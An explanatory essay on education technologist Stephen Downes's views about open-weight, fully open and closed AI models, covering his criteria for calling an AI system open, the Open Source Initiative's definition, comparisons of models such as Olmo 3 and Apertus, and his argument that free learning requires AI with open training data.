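# Stephen Downes on open-source AI and closed corporate AI systems

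## Who Stephen Downes is and what the dispute over open AI is about

Stephen Downes is a Canadian philosopher and education technologist who has sent out OLDaily, a newsletter on online learning, nearly every weekday since 2001. In the newsletter and in longer essays on his blog, Half an Hour, he has taken a side in the AI industry's dispute over openness. Some companies keep their AI models on computers they control and sell access to the models. Others let anyone download a model, and a few also publish the material they trained it on. Downes wants the training material published too, and doubts that a model should be called "open" without it. He came to the subject from education, where he had spent decades pressing for courses and teaching materials that anyone could use.

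### A career in open online learning

In a CV, Downes lists two degrees in philosophy from the University of Calgary and doctoral study at the University of Alberta that ended before the dissertation. He taught philosophy by distance education for Athabasca University for seven years. In 1994 he took a job at Assiniboine Community College in Manitoba, where he moved the college's distance courses from printed packages and telephone calls to the web. He joined the National Research Council (NRC), the Canadian government's research agency, in 2001. Downes (2026) writes in *25 Years of OLDaily* that he retired on 8 April 2026, so interviews from as late as 2025 that introduce him as an NRC researcher are out of date.

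Downes's best-known project is a course he ran in 2008 with George Siemens. In his article "Connectivism", Siemens had proposed that knowledge lies in the connections between people and sources, and that learning means building those connections. He and Downes designed the course to work the way the theory described learning. Participants wrote on their own blogs and wikis, and software Downes had built linked their work together. About 2,200 people joined, and a colleague, Dave Cormier, named the format the massive open online course, or MOOC.

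Companies soon built MOOCs of their own, each on one large central website. In LEARN's *ShiftED Podcast #69 From MOOCs to Mindsets*, Downes says that they all sold out one way or another, "becoming closed products". He names no platforms to support this sweeping claim, but it probably explains some of his wariness about any openness that depends on one company's servers.

Downes has followed open educational resources (OER), meaning teaching materials that anyone may use and share at no cost, since their early days, and he publishes his own work on the same terms. His newsletter, OLDaily, carries a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse it under stated conditions, and has no paywall or advertising. In *Stephen's Retirement FAQ*, Downes (2026) promised to keep it that way after his salary stopped, and asked for a hundred readers to give $10 a month. By late October, the fund had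 reached 29% of its target, according to OLWeekly (2026), the newsletter's Friday digest. Ben Werdmuller, a developer who credits a post by Downes with inspiring his work on the social software Elgg, describes him in *A quarter of a century of open educational technology* as "part reporter, part advocate". That seems about right, and it is a reason to read his reporting with his advocacy in mind.

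Downes does not oppose AI. He uses it to write software "because it's better than I am", and he had ChatGPT, a closed product, write the biography on his website, *Networks, Knowledge, and the Architecture of Learning*. In the LEARN interview, he says there are plenty of reasons to criticise OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, but that AI itself is mathematics about networks, the subject he has worked on all his life, and that it is not going away.

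### How to read OLDaily

Most of Downes's writing about open AI is short comments on other people's articles, so it takes some care to work out his own views. He explained the format in Panke's interview *If we want better AI, we have to become better people*. Each item links to something he found on the web and runs to perhaps 100 or 200 words. The title is always that of the linked article, and his commentary below it may be a summary, an opinion or a tangent. By May 2026 he had filed 40,876 posts in 6,584 issues, including 1,467 articles of his own.

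Downes heads items with the titles of the pieces he links to, so readers who skim can mistake a heading for his own view. In the issue of 14 August 2026, he links to "AI, technofascism, and the unmaking of higher education" "for the record", but he advises against reading past the abstract and dismisses the piece as conspiracy-theory clickbait.

Statements of opinion usually come in the first person. Commenting on an interview with Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, Downes (2026) wrote that "there's going to be a lag in open weight models" because they still cost too much to run. The words "I think" stand in front of that sentence, so it counts as his own prediction and it is fair to hold him to it. (The lag he has in mind seems to be the wait until most people can afford to run such a model. How well the models score on tests is a separate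 matter.)

Quotations that Downes endorses are somewhat weaker evidence of his views. The same August issue of OLDaily (2026) opens with the words "I agree" and then quotes the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. O'Reilly thinks the big AI labs are repeating a mistake that Netscape and Microsoft made in the 1990s, when they shut out developers who did not work for them, and adds that "No one should have a monopoly on innovation". Downes agrees with this passage, but not necessarily with everything else O'Reilly believes about AI, and the passage leaves open whether a company must publish its training data.

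A bare link is even weaker evidence of what Downes thinks. His comment on Krikorian's interview ends with "See also" and the title of another article, "What's going on with open weight models?", but he says nothing about that article. We can conclude at most that he thought it worth reading.

Some items mix other people's views with Downes's own. In a comment on the closure of the OER Foundation in New Zealand, Downes (2026) quotes at length from an article arguing that open resources survive only as public infrastructure. He then points readers to his own views from 2018 as a contrast, so someone who stopped at the quotation would mistake the article's position for his.

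The essays on Half an Hour are easier to use because Downes argues in them at length and in his own voice. In one from 22 October 2026, he lists what he thinks is worth keeping in higher education and puts classes, assignments and credentials at the bottom.

### How a model is made, and what a user can do with it

A language model starts as a huge set of numbers with no useful values. Its makers collect training data, which for large models includes much of the public web, as well as books and computer code. They also write training code, which takes a stretch of text, has the model predict the next word or fragment, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely. The code repeats this an immense number of times. Further training on sample answers and graded attempts turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions.

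The finished numbers are the weights, which Downes describes as the strengths of the connections between units in a network. Anyone who has the weights and a big enough computer can run the model. But nobody can read the training data back out of the weights in any orderly way, so publishing the weights and publishing the data are separate decisions.

The size of computer needed depends on the model. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a log of Chinese releases, *110 posts tagged “ai-in-china”* (2026). It lists Kimi K3, from July 2026, at 2.8 trillion weights and a 1.56-terabyte download, far too large for any home machine. Qwen 3.8 27B, from August, has about a hundredth as many weights, which Willison considers an excellent size for a well-equipped laptop.

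Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed model. People use it through Anthropic's website or app, or pay to use it in their own programs through an application programming interface (API), but they never get the weights. Anthropic sets the price and the rules, and it can alter or retire the model when it likes. If a college has built a course around the model and objects to a change, it can complain or switch to another model.

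Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model. Moonshot first offered it through an API in October 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that early in November the company put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, so that others could run it independently. The same college could now run Kimi on rented or owned machines, keep its students' questions to itself, train the model further on its own material, and continue using it if Moonshot went out of business.

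It could not find out what Kimi was trained on. It might also have to consider the licence. Moonshot's terms for the earlier Kimi K3 require a separate agreement from any business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Willison credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

Olmo 3, which the American non-profit Ai2 released in November 2025, comes with its data and code. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases like this, which outsiders can replicate, modify and study. (Lambert helped build the Olmo family and openly advocates for it.) A teacher who wants to know whether a certain textbook shaped the model's answers can search the training data for it. A researcher with enough money for the computing can remove part of the data, train the model again and see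 what changes.

Switzerland has a comparable model, Apertus, built by two universities and the national supercomputing centre. According to *Apertus*, a notice on the Open Source Initiative's forum, the team also published intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Outsiders can use these to study how the model changed as it learned.

Releases like these are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The finding is somewhat more credible because Mozilla has a stake in open software and no obvious reason to understate its openness. In news stories, an "open" model nearly always means one whose weights people can download.

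### Where things stand in late 2026

The best models are closed, and the best downloadable ones trail them by a few months. The newest measurement is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, in which the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. The figure is the number of days between closed models reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

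Other measurements are broadly similar. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single capabilities index, found in May that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. Mozilla estimated the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The gap looks wider in computer security. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

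The ranking also changes with the test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, shared first place on Epoch's index in October. That same week, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, two points above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no model planned for open release had come so close to the top before. "Three or four months" is a fair summary for general ability, but anyone quoting it should name the test it comes from.

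These figures all concern models with downloadable weights, whether or not the makers published anything else. They do not measure how far behind fully open models like Olmo 3 are, and Downes cares most about that kind of openness. In August he guessed that fully open-source models would take longer to arrive than open-weight ones.

### Three questions in dispute

People who argue about open AI are often arguing about different things, one of which is what counts as open. When the Open Source Initiative set out to define open-source AI, Downes objected that this was "very different from 'open AI'". In his view, people need open AI, which requires training data that is open to everyone. By that standard, Kimi is not open, even though people can freely download it.

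The dispute is also about who should own AI. O'Reilly worries about a monopoly on innovation, which would hurt software developers. Downes is also concerned about learners. He wants learning to be free of charge and open to all, and it is hard to see how it could be if people had to learn with tools that a handful of companies rent out.

The hardest question for his side is whether safety justifies keeping models closed. Anyone who can retrain a downloaded model can also remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and its maker cannot recall the copies. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) raises this worry about cyber and biological capabilities. In the summer of 2026 Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against one. If Barry's figure for the gap between open and closed models holds, in a little over half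 a year anyone will be able to download and alter a model that matches today's closed models in computer security.

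## What Downes requires before calling an AI system open

Downes set out his conditions for calling an AI system open in half a dozen comments between 2023 and 2026, most of them a single paragraph. He repeatedly mentions open training data. Several other conditions appear only once, and it is hard to tell how important he considers them.

### Objections to the Open Source Initiative

In 2023 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, announced an event on how to define open-source AI. Downes was immediately suspicious because the major sponsors included Google, GitHub and Amazon. He wanted an "open AI" whose training data was open to everyone and came from sources "specifically permitting and endorsing such use". The second requirement is much harder to meet, because a company could publish every web page it had copied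 without having asked any of the authors.

In the same comment he quoted Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who treats openness as a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, use through a hosted service, use through an API, downloadable, and fully open. The last two differ mainly in whether the developer also releases components such as the training data. Solaiman's examples of fully open systems include the early language models of EleutherAI, a research collective that published its dataset, the Pile. The OSI refers to "questionable data" in the Pile in *Explaining the concept of Data information*. Downes's demand for permission would probably exclude those models, so he asks for more than Solaiman's fully open level requires.

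In 2024 Downes read about the Open Source Initiative's eighth draft and found more to dislike. The preamble began with the "massive benefits" of open source, which he took to mean that open AI would be pointless if it didn't make money. That reading is uncharitable, because the benefits in the draft go "to everyone" and are autonomy, transparency, reuse and collaborative improvement.

Downes objected that the draft gave people four freedoms, to use, study, modify and share a system, but did not require anyone to distribute the benefits fairly, respect other people's existing freedoms or avoid causing harm. He also disliked the phrase "made available", which suggested to him a product handed down from above. He would have liked the draft to require that a community develop the system, or at least that its makers work in the open.

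The OSI's freedom to use a system covers "any purpose", so it could not simply have added a rule against harm. The two approaches conflict over BLOOM, a language model that, according to Solaiman, more than a thousand researchers built in the open in over thirty working groups. This is about as close to community development as a large model has come. BLOOM's licence also prohibits a list of harmful uses. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the OSI judged that BLOOM would probably meet the definition if its legal terms changed.

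In another comment that year, Downes called the draft's data requirements a "city-wide loophole" for proprietary data. The draft required only enough information for a skilled person to recreate a roughly equivalent system with "the same or similar data", and it made publishing the datasets optional. He was right about that draft, because a company could have complied by describing its private data without releasing it.

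### Wiley's proposal and the two layers Downes adds

David Wiley, who has worked on open education since the late 1990s, approached the problem from the perspective of classroom teaching. *Where Open Education Meets Generative AI* (Wiley, 2024) proposed Open Educational Language Models, each with four openly licensed components. The first is a set of downloadable weights. The second is a collection of open content used to train the model further, so that it gives students hints and questions where an ordinary chatbot would give the answer. The third is a collection of open textbooks and similar material, which software searches for relevant passages to add to each question before the model answers it. The fourth is a set of ready-made prompts for lesson planning, debates and review.

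Wiley compares the weights to a textbook and the other components to the slides and quizzes that come with one. In Wiley's experience, most teachers won't adopt an open textbook without those extras. A school wouldn't need the original training data to copy the whole package to a thumb drive, change it, and run it offline, where no company could collect its students' questions.

On 13 December 2024 Downes replied that Wiley "doesn't go deeply enough". He redrew Wiley's diagram with two more layers, open data (the content used to train the model) and open algorithms (the design of the core architecture, or how the network's units connect and pass on their signals). He named the result Open Educational Artificial Intelligence.

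Downes mistakenly added that nobody, "not even OSI", counted the algorithm as part of openness. The OSI's eighth draft had already listed the model architecture among its required components, and the final definition kept it. This extra requirement excludes very few downloadable models, since nobody can run the weights without knowing the model's architecture.

Downes and Wiley differ mainly over open data. Wiley worries that models trained mostly on Western material will pass a narrow view of the world on to students, and he thinks open weights let teachers do something about it. Open weights do let teachers act once they have noticed the problem, but the training data would help them find it and work out where it came from.

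Downes's two layers are best read as a correction to someone else's diagram, not as a worked-out programme for Open Educational Artificial Intelligence. When the instructional designer Matt Crosslin criticised Wiley's proposal, Downes answered that he had mentioned the idea but didn't "necessarily endorse" it.

Downes raised training data again in March 2025, this time as a question. In *What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?*, Belshaw (2025) had pointed out that people cannot exercise the free-software right to study and change a program if they lack a model's training data. But Belshaw preferred the Open Weight Definition, whose ten conditions forbid, for example, limits on who may use the weights or in what field, and do not require training data. Downes thought the definition worth knowing about, but he wanted another section on whether open data matters. His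 impression was that Belshaw thought it didn't. Belshaw had said that the weights were more interesting than the data.

The most recent statement is *The double-edged sword* (Tlili, Farrow and colleagues, 2025), which Downes co-wrote with five others, including Wiley. The paper warns of "openwashing", in which the makers of proprietary models borrow the language of the open movement. It argues that a yes-or-no definition of openness no longer works, and it calls for "white box" technologies and transparent digital public goods. Downes, who describes his contribution as "not a ton, but definitely not nothing", complained in February 2026 that the paper ends without really explaining what those terms mean. The complaint is fair, because "white box" suggests a system that people can look inside but doesn't settle whether they must be able to see the training data. Wiley and Downes disagree on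 that question, which may be why the phrase stayed vague.

### Why the OSI stopped short of open data

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To meet it, developers must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "sufficiently detailed information about the data used to train the system" for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. This information must describe all the data completely, including where it came from and how the developers selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list the data that is publicly available or that others can obtain from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

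This is stricter than the draft Downes attacked, but it still lets a developer withhold data. Although the definition requires only a list of any data that is free to copy and pass on, the OSI says in its answers to questions that developers must share that data.

The OSI had several reasons for not requiring more. It wanted open-source AI to exist in medicine, where privacy law prevents a hospital from publishing patient records. A second hospital could use a detailed description of the data to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. Rules that protect Indigenous knowledge can also prevent sharing, and a text in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. EU law, for example, allows developers to train on copyrighted text in some circumstances but not to redistribute it, according to an article on All Things Open.

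Disclosure also carries a legal risk. The OSI suspects that closed companies trained on much the same dubious material as open projects, and points out that this is far harder to prove when a company publishes nothing.

Finally, the OSI feared that a strict rule would confine open-source AI to a "tiny" niche. Willison accepted the compromise in 2024 for much the same reason, because a definition that no popular model could meet would be irrelevant. This argument looks weak two years later. None of the open releases Mozilla examined meets the OSI's data requirement, so the popular models don't meet the lenient definition either. The medical and copyright arguments, which don't depend on popularity, have held up better.

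Some critics in the free-software movement shared Downes's doubts. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects, objected that the OSI had settled the matter too early, when there were too few systems to examine, and so tended to accept whatever the first companies had done. It also thought the OSI had shut out the people whose work ends up in training data, an objection close to Downes's point about permission.

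### Four models against the criteria

The table below applies Downes's criteria to four models but does not report his verdicts. The Llama model is Meta's Llama 4. Meta has since moved to a closed model, Muse Spark. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, Meta had not yet released the weights it promised for Muse Spark. The DeepSeek model is V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. Apertus is the Swiss public model.

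| Criterion | Llama 4 | DeepSeek V3 | Olmo 3 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Yes, but not for use in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data open to everyone | No | No | Yes | Yes, through scripts that rebuild it from public datasets |
| Data from sources that permit the use | Unknown | Unknown | Not shown; much of it comes from web crawls | Partly; site owners could opt out |
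| Open architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open or community development | No | No | Partly; a non-profit with university partners | Partly; public universities and a national computing centre |
| Terms on fairness and harm | Limits on use, nothing on fairness | Limits on use, nothing on fairness | No | No; safety advice only |

The licence entries for Llama and DeepSeek draw on Toscano (2025), in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*. Toscano also found that nearly 60% of the models labelled "open" in a large sample from Hugging Face had no licence, so users can't be sure what they may do with them. "Partly" is a generous rating for community development, since nothing suggests that outsiders had much say in how either team built its model.

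The European Open Source AI Index, an independent ranking run by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), gives a similar order. It scores models on fifteen features of openness. In August 2026, Apertus was second and Olmo fourth, with DeepSeek's models around the middle and Llama 4 below them.

None of the four models clearly meets the condition on permission. The *Apertus* team tried hardest. Many website owners keep a file called robots.txt, which lists what automated crawlers may copy. The team checked these files as they stood in January 2025, for up to two million of the largest sites, and removed everything from sites that had blocked AI crawlers, including pages collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. But if a site had no such file, the team treated its pages as usable. That falls short of Downes's condition, because he asked for sources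 that specifically permit and endorse the use.

### What each standard would exclude

If Downes required only open data, he would lose the best downloadable models but keep some good smaller ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares a 32-billion-weight Olmo model with an open-weight Qwen 3 model of the same size. Olmo scored 78% and Qwen 71% on a 2025 high-school mathematics competition, while Olmo scored 58% and Qwen 67% on a set of difficult science questions. So Ai2 was able to publish its data and still build a competitive model of that size. But Kimi K3 has nearly ninety times as many weights, and no model with open data comes near it.

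Apertus did far worse in the same comparison, scoring 0.1% on the mathematics competition. Its stricter data policy is probably not the main cause, since Ai2's own previous model, Olmo 2, scored only 0.9%.

Much less text qualifies if permission is also required. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two models on it, each with 7 billion weights. These performed about as well as models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that enough licensed text exists for a much larger model. The longer of the two training runs used two trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), compared with fifteen trillion for Apertus. Downes also might not count an open licence as an endorsement, because an author who chose one years ago may never have thought about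 AI.

The OSI's definition would let a hospital call its model open source after publishing the weights, the code and a careful description of its patient records. Another hospital could build something similar, but no outsider could rebuild the original or check the description against the records. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a post on the OSI's forum, objects to the definition on these grounds. The OSI replies that it has never required exact reproduction of ordinary software, and that even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run reliably.

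That answer is reasonable for patient records but much less convincing for a general chatbot trained on the public web, because the Apertus team found a way to let others reconstruct its training data. A stricter rule could require developers to open everything they can lawfully share and describe the rest. The OSI's answers to questions come close to this, and the definition would be better if it did too. Downes's comments make no exception for data that nobody can lawfully publish, and it is hard to see how his standard could work in medicine without one.

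Others who want more than weights don't always require the training data itself. In *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), dismisses downloadable weights as mere "open distribution". But HAI's standard accepts a thorough, auditable account of the training data in place of the data.

Few people could rebuild a model even with open data. Training Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end chips, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million, according to Ettinger and colleagues. For a school or a small college, the practical benefit of open data is being able to search it, or to rely on someone else who has searched it.

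### Looser uses of "open source"

Downes doesn't always apply his own standard. In *Stunning breakthroughs from China's DeepSeek AI alarm U.S. rivals*, from early 2025, he quoted a description of DeepSeek as "entirely open source" and raised no objection about the data. In *Why Open Source Matters for AI* (2026), he agreed with O'Reilly about "open source AI", again without setting a condition on data. In March 2026 he wrote that there were many "properly open source models", which is hard to reconcile with a test that so few models pass.

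These remarks don't quite contradict the 2023 comment, in which Downes already ranked "open source AI" below his goal of "open AI". But they mean that when he praises open-source AI without mentioning data, he may be referring only to weights that people can download.

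## Why Downes thinks free learning needs free AI

In September 2024, Downes gave his fullest reason for wanting open training data in the essay *Why Free Learning Needs Free Artificial Intelligence*. Most of it is about education, and he turns to free AI only towards the end. He believes that publishers, universities and AI companies all make money by collecting what a community knows and selling it back, and that only open data protects people from this.

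### The argument and what it rests on

When Downes says learning should be free, he means that it should cost nothing and that it should be open and inclusive. He thinks of learning as basic infrastructure, like roads or a fire service, and his idea of it extends well beyond school to workplace training, news and a way into the job market. He justifies the expense with John Stuart Mill's maxim that people should be able to pursue their own good in their own way. He considers learning necessary for that, though it doesn't guarantee it.

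Downes thinks rich countries would do harm by giving their courses away, because whatever a society spends on learning is also income for the people who provide it. If foreign donors supply Eswatini with free courses, the money goes to course writers in the donor countries, and Eswatini never develops a learning economy of its own. The courses also carry somebody else's values. He wants people everywhere to have access to learning and a chance to earn a living from it.

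Downes calls the existing arrangement colonialism, which he loosely defines as one society taking another's wealth for its own gain and imposing its laws and values. With AI, he says, one sector of the economy does this to all the others. It begins when someone declares that knowledge is a commons, open to all. Companies then borrow John Locke's argument that people who put labour into something from the common stock come to own it, which Downes sums up as "he who picks the apple gets to sell the apple".

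Publishers and universities did this long before AI, so he doubts that blocking or regulating AI would help. He would tax the industry, but he thinks redistributing money would leave communities no better able to teach themselves. He instead favors the model he proposed for OER in earlier work for the OECD, in which people adapt each other's materials, so everyone who uses a resource also produces one. He thinks the real purpose of OER is "for a community to communicate with itself".

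Downes argues that since AI is here to stay, what matters is who owns it. If companies keep the training data to themselves, they may be able to stop anyone else from building AI. Everyone would then pay rising fees for "what was, originally, our own knowledge", and learning could never be free. In a 2025 talk, *Reframing Togetherness*, he called these fees an "AI tax".

To support his conclusion, Downes needs to show that people will depend on AI to learn, that a few companies can keep everyone else from building it, and that having someone else pay the companies' fees wouldn't be enough. The history of colonialism explains why he cares, but his conclusion doesn't require it.

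Downes says little in the essay about why learners will depend on AI. In the 2025 talk, he predicts that AI will make materials for each person when they need them, and that nobody will then bother to write materials in advance in the hope that a teacher uses them. That seems plausible for explanations and exercises, but less obvious for the conversation between learners that he values most.

His claim about exclusion is weaker, because a company that copies a public web page doesn't stop others from copying it too. The danger of exclusion is greater with data that nobody else ever had. In the same talk, Downes expects AI to learn increasingly from cameras, heart-rate monitors and cycling apps, and the company that sells a heart-rate monitor may be the only one with its readings.

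A government could make closed AI free for students by buying access for all of them, just as public schools buy textbooks. Downes can object to this only because he thinks a community should make its own learning materials and not import them from a provider. His argument depends mostly on this belief about OER. People who see education as a service to deliver can accept closed AI as long as somebody pays for it.

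### The 2014 version

Downes had been making much the same case against other opponents for a decade. In *Beyond Free*, a talk he gave in Greenwich in 2014, he said that he and his colleagues had designed MOOCs to address cost and access, but that universities were running them for their own prosperity. He compared the spread of patents and paywalls to enclosure, the fencing-off of common land. He cited a study of fifty New Zealand books, long out of copyright, that found only three in repositories that did not restrict reuse. He also recalled the day a gunman shot police officers in Moncton and the city locked down. The local newspaper left its paywall up, so people turned to social networks and to a small community news site that Downes ran.

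His remedy then was "open content plus conversation", which he said would produce networks of people who teach one another. In the 2024 essay, he adds AI to what these networks need.

He had also become more wary of the word "commons". In 2014 he wanted to defend the commons against enclosure, but ten years later he wrote that he had never meant to create one that businesses could exploit. He said this was the source of his long debate with Wiley, and he accused Wiley's approach to OER of "making the rich richer". He supports this harsh charge only by pointing to Wiley's emphasis on quality and commercialisation. By the end of the essay he is defending the commons again.

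### The exchange with Heather Ross

Downes wrote *What Is the Soul of Open Educational Resources?* in reply to Heather Ross, who works on open education at the University of Saskatchewan. In August 2024, Ross saw the announcement of a talk in which Wiley would urge the movement to shift from OER to generative AI. She responded in *The Soul of Open is In Danger* that generative AI was "the antithesis" of everything she believed open education stood for, and told its promoters to "get off our field". Downes first objected briefly in OLDaily, adding that he had made Wiley's argument himself several years earlier, and then answered her point by point in the essay.

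On access, Ross complained that generative AI makes papers and images for the privileged and harms the people open education tries to help. Downes replied that rich people use roads too, and that AI nearly eliminates the cost of writing learning materials. He said a reasonably educated person could now produce a logic textbook in a day. This is his best reply, and a comment under Ross's own post supports it. The commenter's team had used tools including Google Translate and ChatGPT to translate a children's book into isiXhosa and write arithmetic questions for Ghanaian schools. It was also working on a translation tool for Dagbani, the first language of about six million people, in which only a few books appear each year. Ross agreed that these sounded like good uses, but asked how to balance them against the downsides. These projects show that AI can widen access, but not that the AI has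 to be free, since ChatGPT and Google Translate are both closed products.

Ross raised environmental concerns about the electricity and fresh water that data centres consume. Downes answered that AI would use 80 to 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year by 2027, which he called "a rounding error" compared with world electricity consumption of 24,398 TWh in 2022.

The projection was too low. Data centres of all kinds used about 415 TWh in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Energy demand from AI*. VU Amsterdam's *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025) puts AI's share at an estimated 15–20%, which works out at 62 to 83 TWh. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that consumption by AI-focused data centres then rose 50% in 2025. If AI use as a whole grew that fast, it reached 93 to 125 TWh, so it probably hit the 2027 figure two years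 early. The data scientist Alex de Vries-Gao gave a higher estimate, that AI's demand could hit 23 gigawatts in 2025, or about 200 TWh over a full year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI surpasses 2024 Bitcoin mining in energy usage*.

Even 200 TWh is well under 1% of the world's electricity, so Downes was right about the scale, at least globally. But the share is rising. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030, and data centres of all kinds to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports a more recent IEA projection of roughly 1,000 TWh. "Rounding error" is also the wrong phrase for the United States, where the IEA expects data centres to account for almost half the growth in electricity demand to 2030.

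Downes hoped that AI would save energy elsewhere, and the IEA gives him some support. It estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if industry and governments overcome the barriers to adopting them. Downes didn't answer Ross on water. De Vries-Gao's research suggests that AI's water use in 2025 could match all the bottled water people drink in a year. That estimate is rough because operators don't report AI separately from their other work, as he explains in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*.

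Ross's evidence on representation came from the educator Maha Bali, who had asked several AI tools for examples of terrorist attacks. Almost every answer had Muslim perpetrators. Downes accepted the criticism, but said the bias came from the tools' training data and that commercial media were no better. He proposed that marginalised communities contribute more to the data. This may well improve the models, but if a company owns the result, the communities will once again have given away material that can be sold back to them. His proposal works only with the free AI he later called for in the September essay.

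Finally, Ross wrote that taking other people's work without credit or permission was at least theft and at worst colonisation. Downes replied that colonisation was "a pretty hard argument to make", because AI was no more colonial than any other Western industry. Within about a month, he wrote that using AI results in "a very apparent form of colonialism". He didn't say he had changed his mind, but this was much closer to Ross's view. She still wanted AI out of open education, though, while he wanted communities to own it.

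He also accused Ross of colonialism for telling people to get off "our" field. The charge doesn't fit his own definition of colonialism, since she took nobody's wealth and imposed no laws. His simpler reply, "It's not your field", is better. He had never required people to share his reasons for making OER before they could take part, and saw no reason for her to require them to share hers.

In *AI and community communication*, Doug Belshaw agreed with every point of Downes's reply and wrote that the OER community was prone to gatekeeping. Another critic, Lorna Campbell, complained that such discussions ignored copyright theft, bias, exploited labour and environmental damage. Downes answered that his two essays covered "all these". If by exploited labour Campbell meant the poorly paid workers who label training data, neither essay discusses them.

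### Learning from a work and copying it

Ross also said that gratitude towards the authors behind AI-made materials would "ring hollow" when companies had trained on their work against their wishes. Downes replied that open content doesn't require attribution. That is true of CC0, which authors use to give up their rights, but the standard Creative Commons licences require it.

His main argument was that "learning from content is not the same as copying content". A model trained on millions of sentences learns to write "should be" and not "be should", and it would make no sense to credit anyone for that. In the 2025 talk he went further, saying that a model trained on *War and Peace* learns how often one word follows another but not that the book is about the Napoleonic Wars, so there is no copyright issue.

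He warned his audience that he was oversimplifying, but the error is serious. Current models can describe the plot of *War and Peace* without looking it up, because facts about the book help them predict the words in it. They can also reproduce some of their training text word for word. *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, describes a test case. The Linux kernel's licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms. Suppose someone trains a model on the kernel's source code and releases the model under a licence without that requirement. If the model can write out the kernel, its user has a copy free of the original conditions.

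Anne-Marie Scott writes in *Copyright, licensing, and Open Source AI* that training on this scale doesn't feel fair to many educators, even where companies claim it is legal. Scholars are supposed to name their sources, and Downes's argument about word order doesn't help a teacher who wants to name them.

The September essay has a more interesting version of the argument. Nobody owns a language, because a community produces it together. Downes says that most of what a model takes from an article is the words, grammar and familiar expressions its author had already borrowed from everyone else. An author who claims to own that part makes it easier for an AI company to claim it too. Downes accepts that people own what they create themselves, and thinks this is fairly easy to tell apart from what they borrowed. That is true of grammar, but a textbook's explanation of photosynthesis is harder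 to classify, because it uses common knowledge and may also have taken its author years to get right.

His practical warning is more persuasive. If authors restrict access to their work, the companies that have already copied it keep their models and newcomers can't build any. He told his audience in 2025 that open educators who oppose the use of content by AI are "arguing against open learning". These educators could fairly answer that closed companies need new material too, but those companies can afford to pay for it.

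Downes also wants training data to be published. Even if he is right that training isn't copying, that doesn't justify publishing the data, because publishing a dataset of books and articles distributes copies of them. His claim about training is also hard to reconcile with his wish in 2023 for data from sources that had specifically permitted its use. He may have meant that permission is desirable but not legally required, but he hasn't said so.

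### Hong Minhee and the ownership of models

In January 2026 the free-software developer Hong Minhee asked whether models trained on a commons should be private property. In *Histomat of F/OSS*, Hong answered a blogger who wanted programmers to block AI crawlers and take their code off public sites. Hong thought this would hurt only open models, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already scraped what they needed. "I want my code to be used for LLM training," Hong wrote, but not to make models that AI companies own exclusively.

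Downes agrees about blocking. On the question of ownership, he wrote in March 2026 that "the content isn't going anywhere" and that anyone could train a model on it. He called it absurd to act as though there could only ever be one ChatGPT. Many open models already existed, he wrote, and soon "we will be drowning in them".

He has a point, since training on a text doesn't use it up. Downes found Hong's essay through Ben Werdmuller, whose post about it cited the Swiss model Apertus as an example of what others could build. But Downes's answer is more optimistic than his 2024 essay, in which he feared that a community's shared knowledge would be "lost forever" once companies owned the data. The two views are consistent only if the loss depends on somebody restricting access to the content.

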